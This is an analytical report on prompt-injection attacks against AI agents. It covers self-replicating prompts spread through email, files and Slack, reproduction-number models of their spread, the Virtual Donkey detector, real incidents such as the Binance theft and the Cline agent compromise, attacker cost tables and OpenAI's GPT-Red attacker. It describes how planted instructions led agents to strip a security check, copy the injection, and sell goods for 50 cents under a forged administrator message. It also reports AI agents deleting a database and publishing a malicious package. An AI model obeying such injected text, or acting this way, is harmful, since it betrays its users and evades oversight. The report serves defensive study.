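- A false note, which looked like a record of the agent's own earlier work, led an agent to remove a security check from the script that builds a piece of software.
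- An agent using the chat service Slack followed a trail of messages that seemed relevant to its task. Each one led it further from the user's request, until it sent messages for the attacker and reposted the injection.

In the email and file cases, both the attacking model and its target were research versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a small model. The Slack case used the larger GPT-5.5 on both sides. If the instructions are split over several messages, no single message has to contain the whole attack, which probably makes the attack harder to recognise.

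All of this happened in simulations, with no real mailboxes or files. Cross also points out that each published example shows one agent copying the injection, not a chain of agents infecting one another. The examples are therefore weaker evidence of spread than AgentWorm's five hops, although they come from newer OpenAI models. OpenAI has since made self-copying one of the goals that GPT-Red pursues when it helps train new models. Antipov (2026) reports in *Prompt injection научилась размножаться через письма, файлы и комментарии к коду* that OpenAI keeps its experiments with attacking models on its most protected research computers.

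The email example is the simplest and may be the hardest to guard against. A user asked an assistant to reply to a message from a personal trainer's office and arrange a session. The message contained instructions to reply in Spanish and quote the original in full, and the assistant did both. Its reply therefore carried the instructions back to the trainer's office, where another assistant could follow them.

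Replying in Spanish does little harm, but an attacker could substitute a worse task. The copying needed no jailbreak, since people often quote emails in their replies. Many email programs quote the original automatically, so the instruction might reach the next reader even if the assistant ignored it.

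## What decides whether a self-copying prompt spreads?

A self-copying prompt keeps spreading if each infected system infects, on average, more than one other. This average is the reproduction number, *R*, which epidemiologists also use for diseases. If *R* is below 1, each generation of infections tends to be smaller than the last, and the outbreak dies out. If *R* is above 1, the generations grow until uninfected systems run short or somebody intervenes.

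### Messages, copies and vulnerable recipients

For an email worm such as Morris II, *R* is roughly the product of three numbers:

*R* = *m* × *p* × *v*

Here *m* is the number of messages an infected assistant sends while the prompt stays in its store, *p* is the chance that a message carries a working copy, and *v* is the share of recipients whose systems are vulnerable.

Suppose the travel desk's assistant sends 40 messages before somebody deletes the Lisbon hotel's email, and 20% of them carry a working copy of the prompt. Eight people then receive a copy, so *R* = 8*v*, where *v* is the fraction of recipients who are vulnerable, and *R* exceeds 1 when *v* is above 12.5%. If 5% of recipients are vulnerable, *R* is 0.4, and the outbreak soon ends. If 20% are, *R* is 1.6, and the tenth generation would contain about 110 new infections.

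These figures are averages, and the first few infections depend heavily on luck. If each of the 40 recipients has an independent 4% chance of infection, an outbreak with an *R* of 1.6 still dies out about 35% of the time when it starts from one mailbox.

The example also assumes 40 different recipients, none of them already infected, and no response from defenders. People usually write to the same colleagues repeatedly. If the 40 messages went to ten people, four each, *R* would drop from 1.6 to about 1.2, because a mailbox can be infected only once. Colleagues also often use the same software. Nearly every recipient inside the company might be vulnerable and hardly anyone outside it, so the prompt could spread throughout one firm but not beyond it.

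### Why 20% per email isn't a rate of spread

The 20% comes from Cohen and colleagues' Enron test, which measured only *p*. With 40 messages, a 20% rate gives an *R* of 8 if every recipient is vulnerable and 0.08 if only one in a hundred is.

*p* also usually falls as the mailbox grows, because the worm becomes harder to retrieve. If *p* fell to 2%, *R* would be only 0.8 even if every recipient were vulnerable. If *p* were 20% per email, each client would have to email about 100 different people, all with vulnerable assistants, to cause the 20 new infections given in the later version.

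The projections for AgentWorm depend on a similar assumption. Zhang and colleagues assumed five contacts per round of interaction and multiplied that by the attack's measured success rate on each model. This gave 4.2 new infections per round for the easiest model to infect and 2.0 for the most resistant. These figures cover a single round, although an infection can last for many.

In Zhang and colleagues' model of 40,000 agents, the infected share settles at about 95% to 97% when owners clean up 5% of infections per round. Even when owners clean up half of all infections per round, the share settles at 37% to 58%, because cleaned agents can catch the worm again. If there is also just one contact per round, the worm dies out. Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread in practice, since busy channels would make the hostile message less prominent and people might notice it.

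The number of readers can matter as much as the model's resistance. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) points out that a tenfold drop in success per hop doesn't reduce spread if each message reaches ten times as many agents. On a forum that every agent reads, a prompt would pass the threshold for spreading even against the most resistant model in the paper's comparison once there were more than ten agents. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore treats the reproduction number as something to estimate for each deployment, and a one-step benchmark can't provide that estimate.

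### Reproduction numbers in a simulated office

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured *R* in simulated groups of 30 people who exchanged files. Each person had an assistant with a private memory, and the assistants couldn't message one another. An assistant that read an infected document could save the hidden instructions and later write them into a new document. It also sent the new document to the attacker's server, which put a clean copy of the prompt back into it. Each run started with three infected documents.

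| Model | Assistants infected | *R*, infected by step 15 | *R*, infected in steps 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60–80% | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77–97% | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90–100% | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90–100% | 1.6 | 0.7 |

*R* fell below 1 because few uninfected assistants were left and assistants infected later had less time to infect others. The early estimates are rough because each is based on only 19 to 30 infections. The estimate for Kimi-K2.6 is high partly because one assistant infected 19 others.

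About 53% of infected assistants infected no others, while the 20% that infected the most caused 69% of the transmissions. In one run, a single document kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps and led, directly or indirectly, to 22 of the 30 infections. Clearing an assistant's memory would not have ended that outbreak, because the document was still in circulation.

Limited exposure to infected documents restricted the spread more than the assistants' resistance did. In a separate set of smaller simulations, uninfected assistants adopted the attacker's goal 69% to 100% of the time when they read an infected document, depending on the model, but only 18% to 55% of the documents they read were infected.

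### When the copies get worse

*R* can also fall because later copies work less well than the first. Morris II's steep decline in the 20-hop relay test comes from small losses at each hop, which accumulate because an assistant that never receives the prompt can't pass it on. Gemini 1.5 Pro's 64% after 20 hops means about 98% of copies survived each hop. Even in the worst fall, from 90% to 40% over the last nine hops, roughly 91% survived each hop, which would lower an *R* of 1.6 only to about 1.5.

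Copying worked much less well when assistants had to carry the prompt through memory into an unrelated document. *Share-Borne AI Virus* tests a version without the attacker's server on one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The prompt made at least one hop in 38% of runs, two in 30%, three in 12% and four in 5%. Some chains stopped only because the simulation ran out of assistants to infect.

Copying failed mainly because infected assistants left the prompt out of the documents they wrote, 32% of the time at the first hop and about 65% at the second and third. When they did include it, the instruction to spread survived word for word in 72% to 80% of cases. If the share of documents with a copy falls from 68% to 35%, *R* roughly halves, so an outbreak that began with an *R* of 1.6 would drop to about 0.8 and start to shrink. The figures for the later hops come from few documents, though.

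A projection based only on the first hop leaves out this decline. *EVOMAL* (2026), which models the spread of hostile skills among coding agents, assumes for simplicity that later copies reproduce as well as the attacker's original.

### Agent Smith and the speed of an outbreak

An image file can avoid copying errors because software passes it on unchanged. In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) altered an image so that agents would retrieve it and produce a chosen harmful sentence. In each round of their simulation, the agents form random pairs. One agent in each pair picks an image from its album and asks the other about it, and the other answers and saves the image.

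Let *c* be the share of agents that carry the image, β the chance that an infected questioner infects a clean partner, and γ the chance that an infected agent recovers in a given round. Then

d*c*/d*t* = β*c*(1 − *c*)/2 − γ*c*.

The first term counts new infections, halved because only half of the agents ask questions. The second counts recoveries. An infected agent stays infected for 1/γ rounds on average and asks a question in half of them, so in a clean population

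*R* = β/(2γ).

Gu and colleagues show that the infection dies out if β ≤ 2γ, or equivalently if *R* ≤ 1. Otherwise, the infected share of agents settles at 1 − 2γ/β. For example, if β is 0.8 and γ is 0.1, *R* is 4 and the infected share settles at three quarters.

The time it takes to infect a given share of agents grows only with the logarithm of the population. If every contact transmits the image and no agent recovers, infecting a billion agents takes about 14 more rounds than infecting a million.

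In the largest simulation, nearly all of one million agents were infected within 27 to 31 rounds. The researchers started with 1,024 infected agents to save computing, although the paper presents the result as coming from one. By their formula, starting with one would add at least about 14 rounds, so the spread would still be fast.

An agent's recovery depended on the size of its image album, because each new image pushed out the oldest. In tests with 256 agents, cutting the album from ten images to two slowed the outbreak but didn't stop it. The share of agents producing the harmful sentence in round 16 fell from 78–90% to 44–56%. The outbreak depended on the optimised image, since a handwritten text prompt infected none of the agents. It also depended on random pairing, which lets an infection reach any part of the population quickly.

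### Feedback between two kinds of agent

Real agents differ in whom they can reach, and averaging over them can hide a route by which an infection keeps returning. Matsuoka's *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* gives an example with two classes of agents and invented numbers. Networked agents can write to shared files or send messages. More isolated agents mostly work alone but read some of what the networked agents produce.

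| One infected agent | New networked infections | New isolated infections |
|---|---|---|
| Networked | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Isolated | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Neither class could sustain an outbreak by itself, because each infected agent infects, on average, fewer than one other of its own class. But networked and isolated agents also infect each other. Starting from one networked agent, the expected number of new infections is 1.15 in the first generation, 1.26 in the second and 1.38 in the third. The growth factor per generation settles at 1.092, which is the spectral radius of the table (its largest eigenvalue when treated as a matrix). With several classes, the spectral radius replaces *R*.

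If *a* and *d* are the within-class numbers, both below 1, and *b* and *c* are the cross-class ones, the outbreak grows when

*bc* > (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*).

In the example, 0.22 is greater than 0.1375. Matsuoka then supposes that the company isolates messages, quarantines imported files, locks the agents' saved state and removes infections faster. These measures lower all four numbers and reduce the spectral radius to 0.381. Completely blocking either cross-class route would also be enough, since that alone would reduce the radius to 0.75. A company that tests each kind of agent separately could miss the feedback between them.

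### The Virtual Donkey and its false alarms

A detector can lower *R* by stopping some of the copies. Cohen and colleagues' Virtual Donkey uses the fact that Morris II has to repeat its input. After the model writes a draft, the detector compares it with each email in the context, using three standard measures of overlapping words and phrases. A small classifier then uses the highest score on each measure to decide whether to warn the user, without another call to a language model.

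When its cut-off was set to catch every worm in the test, the detector had a false-positive rate of 0.015, or about one false alarm in 66 clean drafts. Half of the test drafts contained the worm, so nearly 99% of the alarms were correct.

Worms would be much rarer in an ordinary office. Suppose 10 drafts in 10,000 contain one. The detector catches all 10 but also flags 1.5% of the other 9,990, about 150 drafts, so only 6% of its alarms are real. If only one draft in 10,000 contains a worm, less than 1% of the alarms are real. The user decides whether to send a flagged draft, and after a hundred false alarms many users would probably stop checking.

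Cohen and colleagues also tried the detector on worms and emails unlike those in its training data.

| Test data | Worms caught, standard cut-off | False alarms, standard cut-off | False alarms when set to catch every worm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 100% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| New jailbreaks | 98.8% | 2.6% | 49% |
| Worm that adds a phishing link | 99.3% | 1.3% | 82% |
| Worm that adds advertising | 99.9% | 1.6% | 88% |
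| Hillary Clinton's emails | 93.6% | 12.3% | 86% |

Perfect detection is therefore impractical on most unfamiliar data, but a detector can bring *R* below 1 without it. The detector has to stop a share of copies greater than 1 − 1/*R*, which is 37.5% when *R* is 1.6 and 87.5% when *R* is 8. Even the 93.6% in the last row would be enough in both cases if every infected assistant ran the detector and users heeded its warnings.

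A worm that rewords itself with each copy is a more serious problem because the overlap would shrink, and lowering the cut-off to compensate would flag more ordinary replies that quote an earlier email. Cohen and colleagues haven't tested worms designed to evade the detector, so nobody knows how many it would miss. Rewording can also weaken a worm, as it did when AgentWorm spread by direct message, but Zha and Wang's method searches for texts that still work after rewording.

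A check that looks for instructions may catch reworded prompts better than one that looks for repetition. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports a test of an existing classifier that looks for instructions to an assistant in its saved memories. The classifier flagged all 12 infected memories that a language model had reworded, but also all 24 legitimate memories that contained instructions, such as a user's request to confirm totals before ordering. When the researchers had it check instead whether an instruction seemed to come from somebody other than the user, it flagged four of the 24 legitimate memories and still caught every infected memory from the main attack.

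## Which of these attacks have been used by real attackers?

Criminals have attacked the infrastructure around language models many times, but mostly without tricking a model. They have stolen login details, hidden malicious code in add-ons and used servers left open. Real attackers have also planted text, mainly to promote companies or spread propaganda. No public report confirms that a self-replicating prompt has spread among real users.

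### What counts as evidence

Matsuoka's *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* sorts evidence about attacks into four levels. In simplified form, they are:

| Level | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test | Researchers carry out the attack on a system they control | Morris II in mailboxes built from Enron emails |
| Flaw in a real product | The product does what the attack needs, but nobody is known to have exploited it except researchers | EchoLeak |
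| Confirmed attack | Somebody harms a real system, or investigators verify that something in public circulation is hostile | Add-ons that steal keys from OpenClaw users |
| Hypothesis | Somebody argues that the attack could happen, without having observed it | A dormant instruction makes thousands of agents delete their companies' files |

Matsuoka grades each step of an attack separately, and these grades can't be combined into a grade for the whole attack. If one attacker plants text in an assistant's memory and another steals passwords through an add-on, both steps have happened, but nobody has shown that a planted memory can lead to stolen passwords.

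The "confirmed attack" level also covers both attempted and successful attacks. A hostile web page proves that somebody tried to influence a model, but not that a model read the page or that anyone acted on the answer.

Published counts often mix these levels. Intrinsec's *Enterprise LLM Threat Atlas*, a security company's review from July 2026, lists 20 real incidents and 16 research cases. At least four of the 20 weren't attacks. In one, a coding agent deleted a company's database and its backups in about nine seconds while trying to fix a problem. Two were software bugs at Microsoft and OpenAI. The fourth was an experiment. Researchers published a harmless-looking add-on that reached about 26,000 agents, and then changed its instructions from their own server.

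### Propaganda and planted recommendations

Intrinsec lists no real case of anyone poisoning a company's document store. The known campaigns have targeted the public web and assistants' memories instead.

The best-known propaganda campaign is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. The sites have few human readers, so researchers suspect they exist mainly to be picked up by search engines and the programs that collect text for language models. In March 2025, NewsGuard, which rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the network. The chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time. Some of the prompts were leading questions or requests to write up the false story, which probably raised the rate.

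Alyukov and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller effect in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. In their tests of four chatbots, 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to a Pravda site. Those references appeared mostly when a question had few better sources, which is also how Germain's invented hot-dog contest got into chatbots' answers. The network's sites do reach some answers, but neither test shows that they have changed what many people believe.

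Companies have used a more direct method. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers described websites with "Summarize with AI" buttons that opened an assistant with a prompt already filled in, much as the Reprompt attack did. The prompt also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, according to Intrinsec.

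That is good evidence of attempted memory poisoning, but the count doesn't show how many people clicked the buttons, how many assistants saved the instruction or whether any recommendation changed. Criminals seem to have been slower to adopt the method. David Kasabji of the security company Conscia says in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that most demonstrations still come from researchers and that attackers aren't using the method broadly yet.

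Malware authors have tried planted text too. SentinelOne found Mac malware, which it named macOS.Gaslight, with false system messages hidden inside. Security analysts often use a language model to help examine suspicious files. The messages may lead the model to produce a false report that the analysis has crashed or run out of memory, and the analyst may then give up or distrust the results. Intrinsec names no investigation that the malware derailed.

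### How thieves get at data and servers

Researchers demonstrated EchoLeak, ZombieAgent and similar attacks, but known data thieves have mostly used simpler methods. In January 2026, reports described 16 browser extensions that posed as tools for ChatGPT and stole the tokens that keep users logged in. A thief with a stolen token can open the victim's past conversations.

Attackers also look for exposed AI servers. The security company Pillar set up a decoy of one and recorded 35,000 attack sessions in about 40 days. Some attackers checked which models a server offered and then sold access to it. Intrinsec reports that in June 2026 another security company, Sysdig, described attackers who used somebody else's Ollama server to analyse network scans and suggest how to break into further targets. These attackers wanted computing power more than data.

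### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took cryptocurrency worth about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. It was the biggest theft of its kind on record, and the attackers used one of the exchange's own AI tools along the way. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) summarises the company's first incident report:

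1. *June.* An engineer who wanted to install an AI coding tool downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing software. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned about the engineer's role and colleagues.
2. *September.* Attackers posing as company executives recruited a second employee and set a coding exercise that contained malware. This gave them access to the employee's work computer.
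3. *20 October.* From that computer, they used the internal AI tool to take control of two other engineers' devices. One of the devices had permission to deploy software on Binance's systems.
4. *29 October.* They used stolen credentials to deploy a malicious program, which started the theft.

The program gave the attackers access to the service that signs transactions. They moved 233 million units of one currency, XRP, out of five wallets in four minutes, according to Fakti's *Binance reveals details of large-scale cyberattack*. Binance later froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion. The FBI blamed a North Korean state hacking group. The sister of North Korea's leader called the accusation a "grave political provocation".

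Only the third step is known to have depended on the AI tool. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, called its use a new element, according to UA.News' *Expert says Binance’s internal AI was used in hack*. Segal pointed out that the tampered installer, the false recruiter, the malicious file, the reused credentials and the overly broad permissions didn't require a language model. The third step still mattered because it led the attackers to a device with the permission they needed, though nobody has shown that they couldn't have reached it another way.

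It is also unclear what the attackers did to the tool. The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) quotes a Binance statement that refers only to "compromised internal AI tooling". IT Pro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* says the attackers took advantage of a flaw in the tool. They might have given it hostile instructions, exploited an ordinary bug, or used it with the permissions of the employee whose computer they controlled. Binance has confirmed that an AI tool was misused, but prompt injection remains a hypothesis. Binance's findings are preliminary, and it has promised reviews by outside experts.

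### Malicious add-ons

Criminals have also used add-on skills to spread malware, the same route that AgentWorm used in its most successful tests. In February 2026, the security company Bitdefender found that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed were malicious. Many of these were copies of one another under slightly different names. Some ran disguised commands that downloaded a program for stealing passwords from Macs. Others were described as backup tools but searched the user's files for private keys and sent them to the attacker.

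A larger study of 98,380 skills from two marketplaces found a far lower rate. It confirmed 157 as malicious, or about 0.16%, as Matsuoka reports. A single attacker who imitated well-known brands was responsible for 54% of them. The marketplaces removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

One rate is about a hundred times the other, probably because the studies chose skills differently and used different standards of proof. The larger study screened every skill automatically, ran the suspicious ones to see what they did and had experts review the results, so it probably missed some malicious skills. Bitdefender's sample came from a marketplace where attackers were republishing the same skills in bulk. Neither rate measures how many users installed a malicious skill.

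These skills are mostly ordinary malware in a new kind of package. The attackers spread them by publishing more copies, rather than by making agents recommend them to other agents, as AgentWorm did.

### Software packages and coding assistants

Programmers build software from packages that other people publish, so one altered package can reach thousands of computers. In August 2025, attackers published altered versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software. The malicious code looked for AI coding assistants on the developer's computer and prompted them to search for files that might contain passwords and keys. This was a confirmed misuse of assistants, but the malware was already running on the computer. It did part of the search itself and could have done all of it.

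Planted text played a larger part in an attack on Cline, an AI coding tool. Its developers used an agent to sort problem reports, which anybody could submit. Security researcher Adnan Khan showed that an instruction in a report's title could make this agent run commands, which could let an attacker get the keys for publishing new versions of Cline. In February 2026 somebody published an unauthorised version that installed OpenClaw on developers' computers. Khan said that another person had found his test and used it to get the keys. If so, this is one of the clearest cases of a hidden instruction leading to a real attack, although Intrinsec lists it as a research case.

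Other package attacks targeted AI software but used methods that would also have worked on packages unrelated to AI. In March 2026, criminals obtained the publishing credentials for LiteLLM, a widely used program that passes requests to language models, and released two malicious versions that collected cloud passwords and other access keys. Intrinsec attributes the attack to a group called TeamPCP.

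### No confirmed self-replicating prompt

Some attacks on software packages copy themselves. In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud stole developers' publishing keys and used them to add itself to other packages that those developers maintained. But Shai-Hulud was ordinary code and, unlike a self-copying prompt, didn't need a language model to read, follow or reproduce it.

News reports also use "AI worm" for a program in which a language model works out how to break into each new machine. Matsuoka describes a laboratory test in which one copied itself to an average of about 20 of the 33 machines on an isolated network. This threat differs from a self-replicating prompt because the attacker supplies the model instead of hijacking the victim's.

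Software can spread without copying itself. During a security test, an Anthropic model that had internet access by mistake published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. In about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran the package, which did not make new copies of itself. No outside attacker was involved.

The public evidence on self-replicating prompts comes only from laboratory tests, including AgentWorm's test of a real agent program. According to CBINEWS, OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had seen no sign of its examples in real security incidents or anywhere outside training environments. PromptRiskDB, which reproduces MITRE's entry on the technique, labels Morris II an exercise. *The rise of Moltbook*, an article about a social network for AI agents, explains how a prompt might spread between OpenClaw agents through a skill, but describes no actual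 case.

Matsuoka found no public record, up to 5 August 2026, of the larger attack in which a dormant instruction reaches many agents, then activates and destroys data on all of them.

### Why the record is incomplete

Victims don't always notice an attack. Matsuoka reports that Anthropic's models broke into several organisations' real systems during misconfigured tests, and that two of the organisations Anthropic contacted hadn't detected anything. A poisoned answer is even easier to miss, because an employee who gets the wrong hotel limit will probably assume the assistant made a mistake.

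Investigators may also struggle to identify the cause. A tampered model, a poisoned memory and an instruction in a recent email can all make an agent take the same action, and its activity log may look the same in each case. A company that keeps only this log can see that the agent sent a file, but can't tell what caused it to do so.

Those who know about an attack may disclose little, or disclose it late. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *What Also Happened*, describes how OpenAI notified dozens of outside organisations about incidents caused by its own agents and let those organisations decide whether to go public. There were too many incidents to sort through quickly. These incidents did not involve outside attackers, but customers would also have had to rely on OpenAI for evidence of an attack like ZombieAgent.

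Early reports can also be wrong. The day after the Binance theft, experts in The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) saw no sign that the attackers had used AI. Four days later, Binance disclosed that its internal tool had played a part.

These gaps probably hide more cases of retrieval poisoning than of self-copying prompts. One false passage in a company's document store may leave no sign that would prompt an investigation. A self-copying prompt that spread to thousands of mailboxes would leave a copy in each, so a large outbreak would be hard to miss. An outbreak that died out after two or three hops could still easily go unnoticed.

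## How much skill and compute do the attacks need?

In known cases, criminals have mostly stolen logins and published tampered software. Attacks through a language model may be too hard for them, or the older methods may still pay well enough. The experiments are a better guide to difficulty, because many researchers reported what the attacker had to know, how many queries the attack took and sometimes what it cost.

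An attacker faces four separate costs:

- *Access.* The attacker needs a place to write text that the system will read, or an account that can read its answers.
- *Knowledge.* The attacker may have to learn how the system is built, such as which embedding model it uses or which links it blocks.
- *Search.* The attacker has to find a text that works, by writing it, by trial and error or by computation.
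- *Upkeep.* The attack has to survive after somebody deletes the text, closes the account or fixes the flaw.

Computing power mainly helps attackers search faster. It does little for an attacker who cannot add text to the retrieval store.

| Attack | Access | Knowledge | Search | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented hot-dog contest (2026) | A personal website | None of the system | 20 minutes of writing | Not reported |
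| PoisonedRAG, copied question (2024) | Five texts in the store | The user's question | One to three model queries per text | Not reported |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box (2024) | Five texts in the store | The question and the retriever's parameters | About 26 seconds of computing per text | Not reported |
| Optimised trigger (2026) | One text in the store | The question and the embedding model | Up to 150,000 strings per question | $0.21 per question |
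| MINJA (2025) | An account on an agent with a shared memory | What the victim will ask about | 10 or 15 attack queries per target | Not reported |
| Document extraction by adaptive steering (2024) | An account | The embedding algorithm | 800 queries | Not reported |
| Membership inference (2025) | An account and a copy of the document | None of the system | 30 questions | Under $0.02 per document to prepare |
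| Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | A customer account | The book's opening | 258 tries at a jailbreak | About $120 for the requests to continue |
| Last layer of OpenAI's ada (2024) | A customer account | How the interface reports token scores | Automated queries | $4 |
| EchoLeak (2025) | The victim's email address | Copilot's filter, link rules and approved sites | One long email, not tuned to the retriever | Not reported |
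| AgentWorm (2026) | Membership of a group chat | Where the agent keeps its rules | Up to three tries per agent | Not reported |

A determined amateur could afford any of these sums, but they cover only queries and computing, not the researchers' time. The table also understates how hard it is to get access, because in most of the poisoning tests the researchers put the texts into the store themselves.

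Few researchers have measured how much work it takes to keep an attack working. Once an assistant has saved a false memory, the attacker doesn't have to do anything to maintain it. An attack on a hosted product can suddenly stop working, because the provider can repair the product for every customer at once, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak. After a repair like that, attackers need a new flaw.

### Where expertise helps

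Gradient search requires the most from an attacker, including the skill to program it. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) write in *GPT-Red* that automated searches for attack strings often take very many queries and that the strings they find transfer poorly to new models.

Optimizing the attack input sometimes helps, as it did for the image in Agent Smith and the strings in MARAGE. But in PoisonedRAG and the product-search test, plain text worked at least as well as optimized text.

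An optimised trigger relies on an embedding collision, in which two unrelated texts have nearly the same embedding. The computing is cheap, at 21 cents per question in the table. The larger obstacle is knowing which embedding model the target uses, since a trigger built for one model may fail on another.

Poisoning a model's training data also takes good timing. Developers often train on dated snapshots of the web, so a false sentence on Wikipedia has to be on the page when somebody takes the snapshot, and volunteers may remove it within minutes. The attacker then waits months for the finished model and can't easily tell whether the edit had any effect. An attacker who plants text for a system that searches the live web can see the result much sooner and try again.

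### The difficulty ratings

In their taxonomy of attacks on educational systems, Zahid and colleagues rate the complexity of seven of 11 infrastructure attacks as high, compared with 15 of 39 attacks on models. "High" means the attacker needs specialised methods or in-depth knowledge of the system. "Medium" means the attack takes several steps but no specialised tools, and "low" means it takes a single step or little expertise.

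The seven include ransomware, break-ins through the supply chain and measuring a processor's power consumption. Most of the attacks in the table above would fall under "model" in this scheme, where the ratings are lower. Indirect prompt injection is rated medium. Training data extraction and planting false text in Wikipedia before a model's training are both rated low, though the Wikipedia rating seems too low given the problem of timing.

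The ratings are judgements based on a review of the literature, and they aren't always consistent. Poisoning a specialised dataset is rated medium in the paper's text but low in its table, and poisoning fine-tuning data is rated high in the text but medium in the table.

Zahid and colleagues also score the risk of each attack to schools and universities, as the average of five ratings from 0 to 10:

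risk = (damage + reproducibility + exploitability + affected users + discoverability) / 5

Three of the five ratings rise as an attack gets easier. Ransomware averages 7, with a 5 for reproducibility, assuming the attackers do the work themselves. Zahid and colleagues point out that criminals can also rent ransomware, which would raise reproducibility to 10. They give the new average as 9.5, but changing only that rating gives 8. The example shows a weakness in any fixed rating of difficulty, because attackers can sometimes buy a skill they lack. Zahid and colleagues also expect other experts to choose different scores.

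### What takes little skill

An attacker needs no technical training to copy a question into a false document, reuse a jailbreak posted online, or put an instruction in a support ticket, as in the ServiceNow case.

An agent may do the technical work for the attacker. Hackaday's *Prompt Injection Tricks AI Into Downloading And Executing Malware* (2025) describes a test of Claude Computer Use, an experimental Anthropic tool that operated a virtual computer. A security researcher who publishes as wunderwuzzi set up a web page with a link to a malicious program. The first version of the page failed, so the researcher rewrote it in plain language to present the program as a support tool. Claude then downloaded the file, found it on the disk, changed its permissions so that it could run, and ran it. This was one success against an early tool, with no count of failures, and the attack required an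 agent that was already allowed to download and run programs.

Finding such a flaw usually takes more skill than exploiting it. Developing EchoLeak and the ServiceNow attack required detailed knowledge of each product, but once a method is public, others can follow it, as someone apparently did in the Cline case.

Attackers need expert skill to find new flaws in well-defended products or to attack servers and hardware, but not to publish a false page about an obscure subject or add a poisoned document to a store that outsiders can write to.

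### How OpenAI trained an attacker

Computing power can also replace some of the skill needed for discovery. GPT-Red, the OpenAI model that found self-copying prompts, is the clearest example. Wallace and colleagues began with GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and trained it through self-play, in which an attacking model and several defending models learn by competing. Each round went roughly like this:

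1. The training software chose a task for a defender, such as searching the web or handling email, and a harmful goal for GPT-Red, such as sending out simulated private data.
2. GPT-Red could change one tool result or a few unprotected files. It wrote an attack, tried it on the defender, studied the response and revised the attack.
3. Automatic checks gave no reward to an attack that broke these limits.
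4. The defender met the final attack in the middle of its task. GPT-Red earned a reward if the attack reached its goal, and the defender earned one if it resisted and finished the original task.
5. The software adjusted both models to make rewarded behaviour more likely.

Because the defenders kept improving, GPT-Red had to keep finding new methods. Its early attacks were direct commands to ignore previous instructions. Later ones imitated the defender's own written reasoning, so that the defender treated the attacker's conclusion as its own. In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, whereas a variety of defenders pushed it to look for weaknesses particular to each.

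The training used about as much computing as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning (the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards) on its recent GPT-5 models. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest published training run of its kind for safety. They don't give the cost, but it was probably far more than most criminal groups could afford.

### Did the computing buy skill?

OpenAI's project summary, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of scenarios in a recreated public contest, compared with 13% for human attackers. The target was GPT-5.1, and the scenarios differed from those in GPT-Red's training.

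Part of that gap came from practice on the target. GPT-5.5 without the special training roughly matched the human attackers when it wrote a single attack. It did considerably better when it could first test attacks on GPT-5.1, and GPT-Red did better still. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

The result for GPT-5.5 may matter more for ordinary attackers than GPT-Red's 84%, because OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use but sells access to its production models. If a commercial model refuses to write an attack, an attacker can look for a jailbreak or run an open-weight model. An amateur may therefore be able to get help at about the level of the contest's human attackers without training a model.

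GPT-Red's extra training mattered most on difficult targets. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent built on GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-Red on the easier tasks, but GPT-Red kept finding attacks on the harder ones after GPT-5.5 stalled.

GPT-Red also attacked a real system, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation, then sent the live agent a message with false details that made it appear to come from a trusted administrator. In response, the agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordered a new item worth more than $100 and offered it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. Impersonating an administrator is an old trick, and GPT-Red used the computing to find a version that worked on this agent. But OpenAI had given GPT-Red a description of the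 agent and a close simulation of it, which an outsider would have had to obtain or build.

That advantage matters because an attack that works on one model may fail on another, as often happened in an early training run against nine defenders. More compute makes the search easier, but the attacker still needs access to the target or something very similar.

### The failures that remained

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 to resist them. How often GPT-5.6 still failed depends greatly on the test.

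| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Share that still succeeded |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% |
| Direct injections that imitate the model's reasoning | 4.1% |
| New indirect injections by GPT-Red in the contest scenarios | Under 4% |
| Hard attacks and kinds of task held back from training | 11% to just under 50% |
| Human attacks from the contest | 0% |

The 0.05% figure comes from OpenAI's summary and is for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a direct injection, the attacker writes to the model as a user or developer, so this figure doesn't measure attacks through a poisoned document or email. The third and fourth rows are closer to that case. For the fourth, Wallace and colleagues held back the stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks, whole sets of tasks, and everything involving coding agents. Some of the failures may be grading errors, since Wallace and colleagues note that ambiguous cases sometimes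 make a perfect score impossible.

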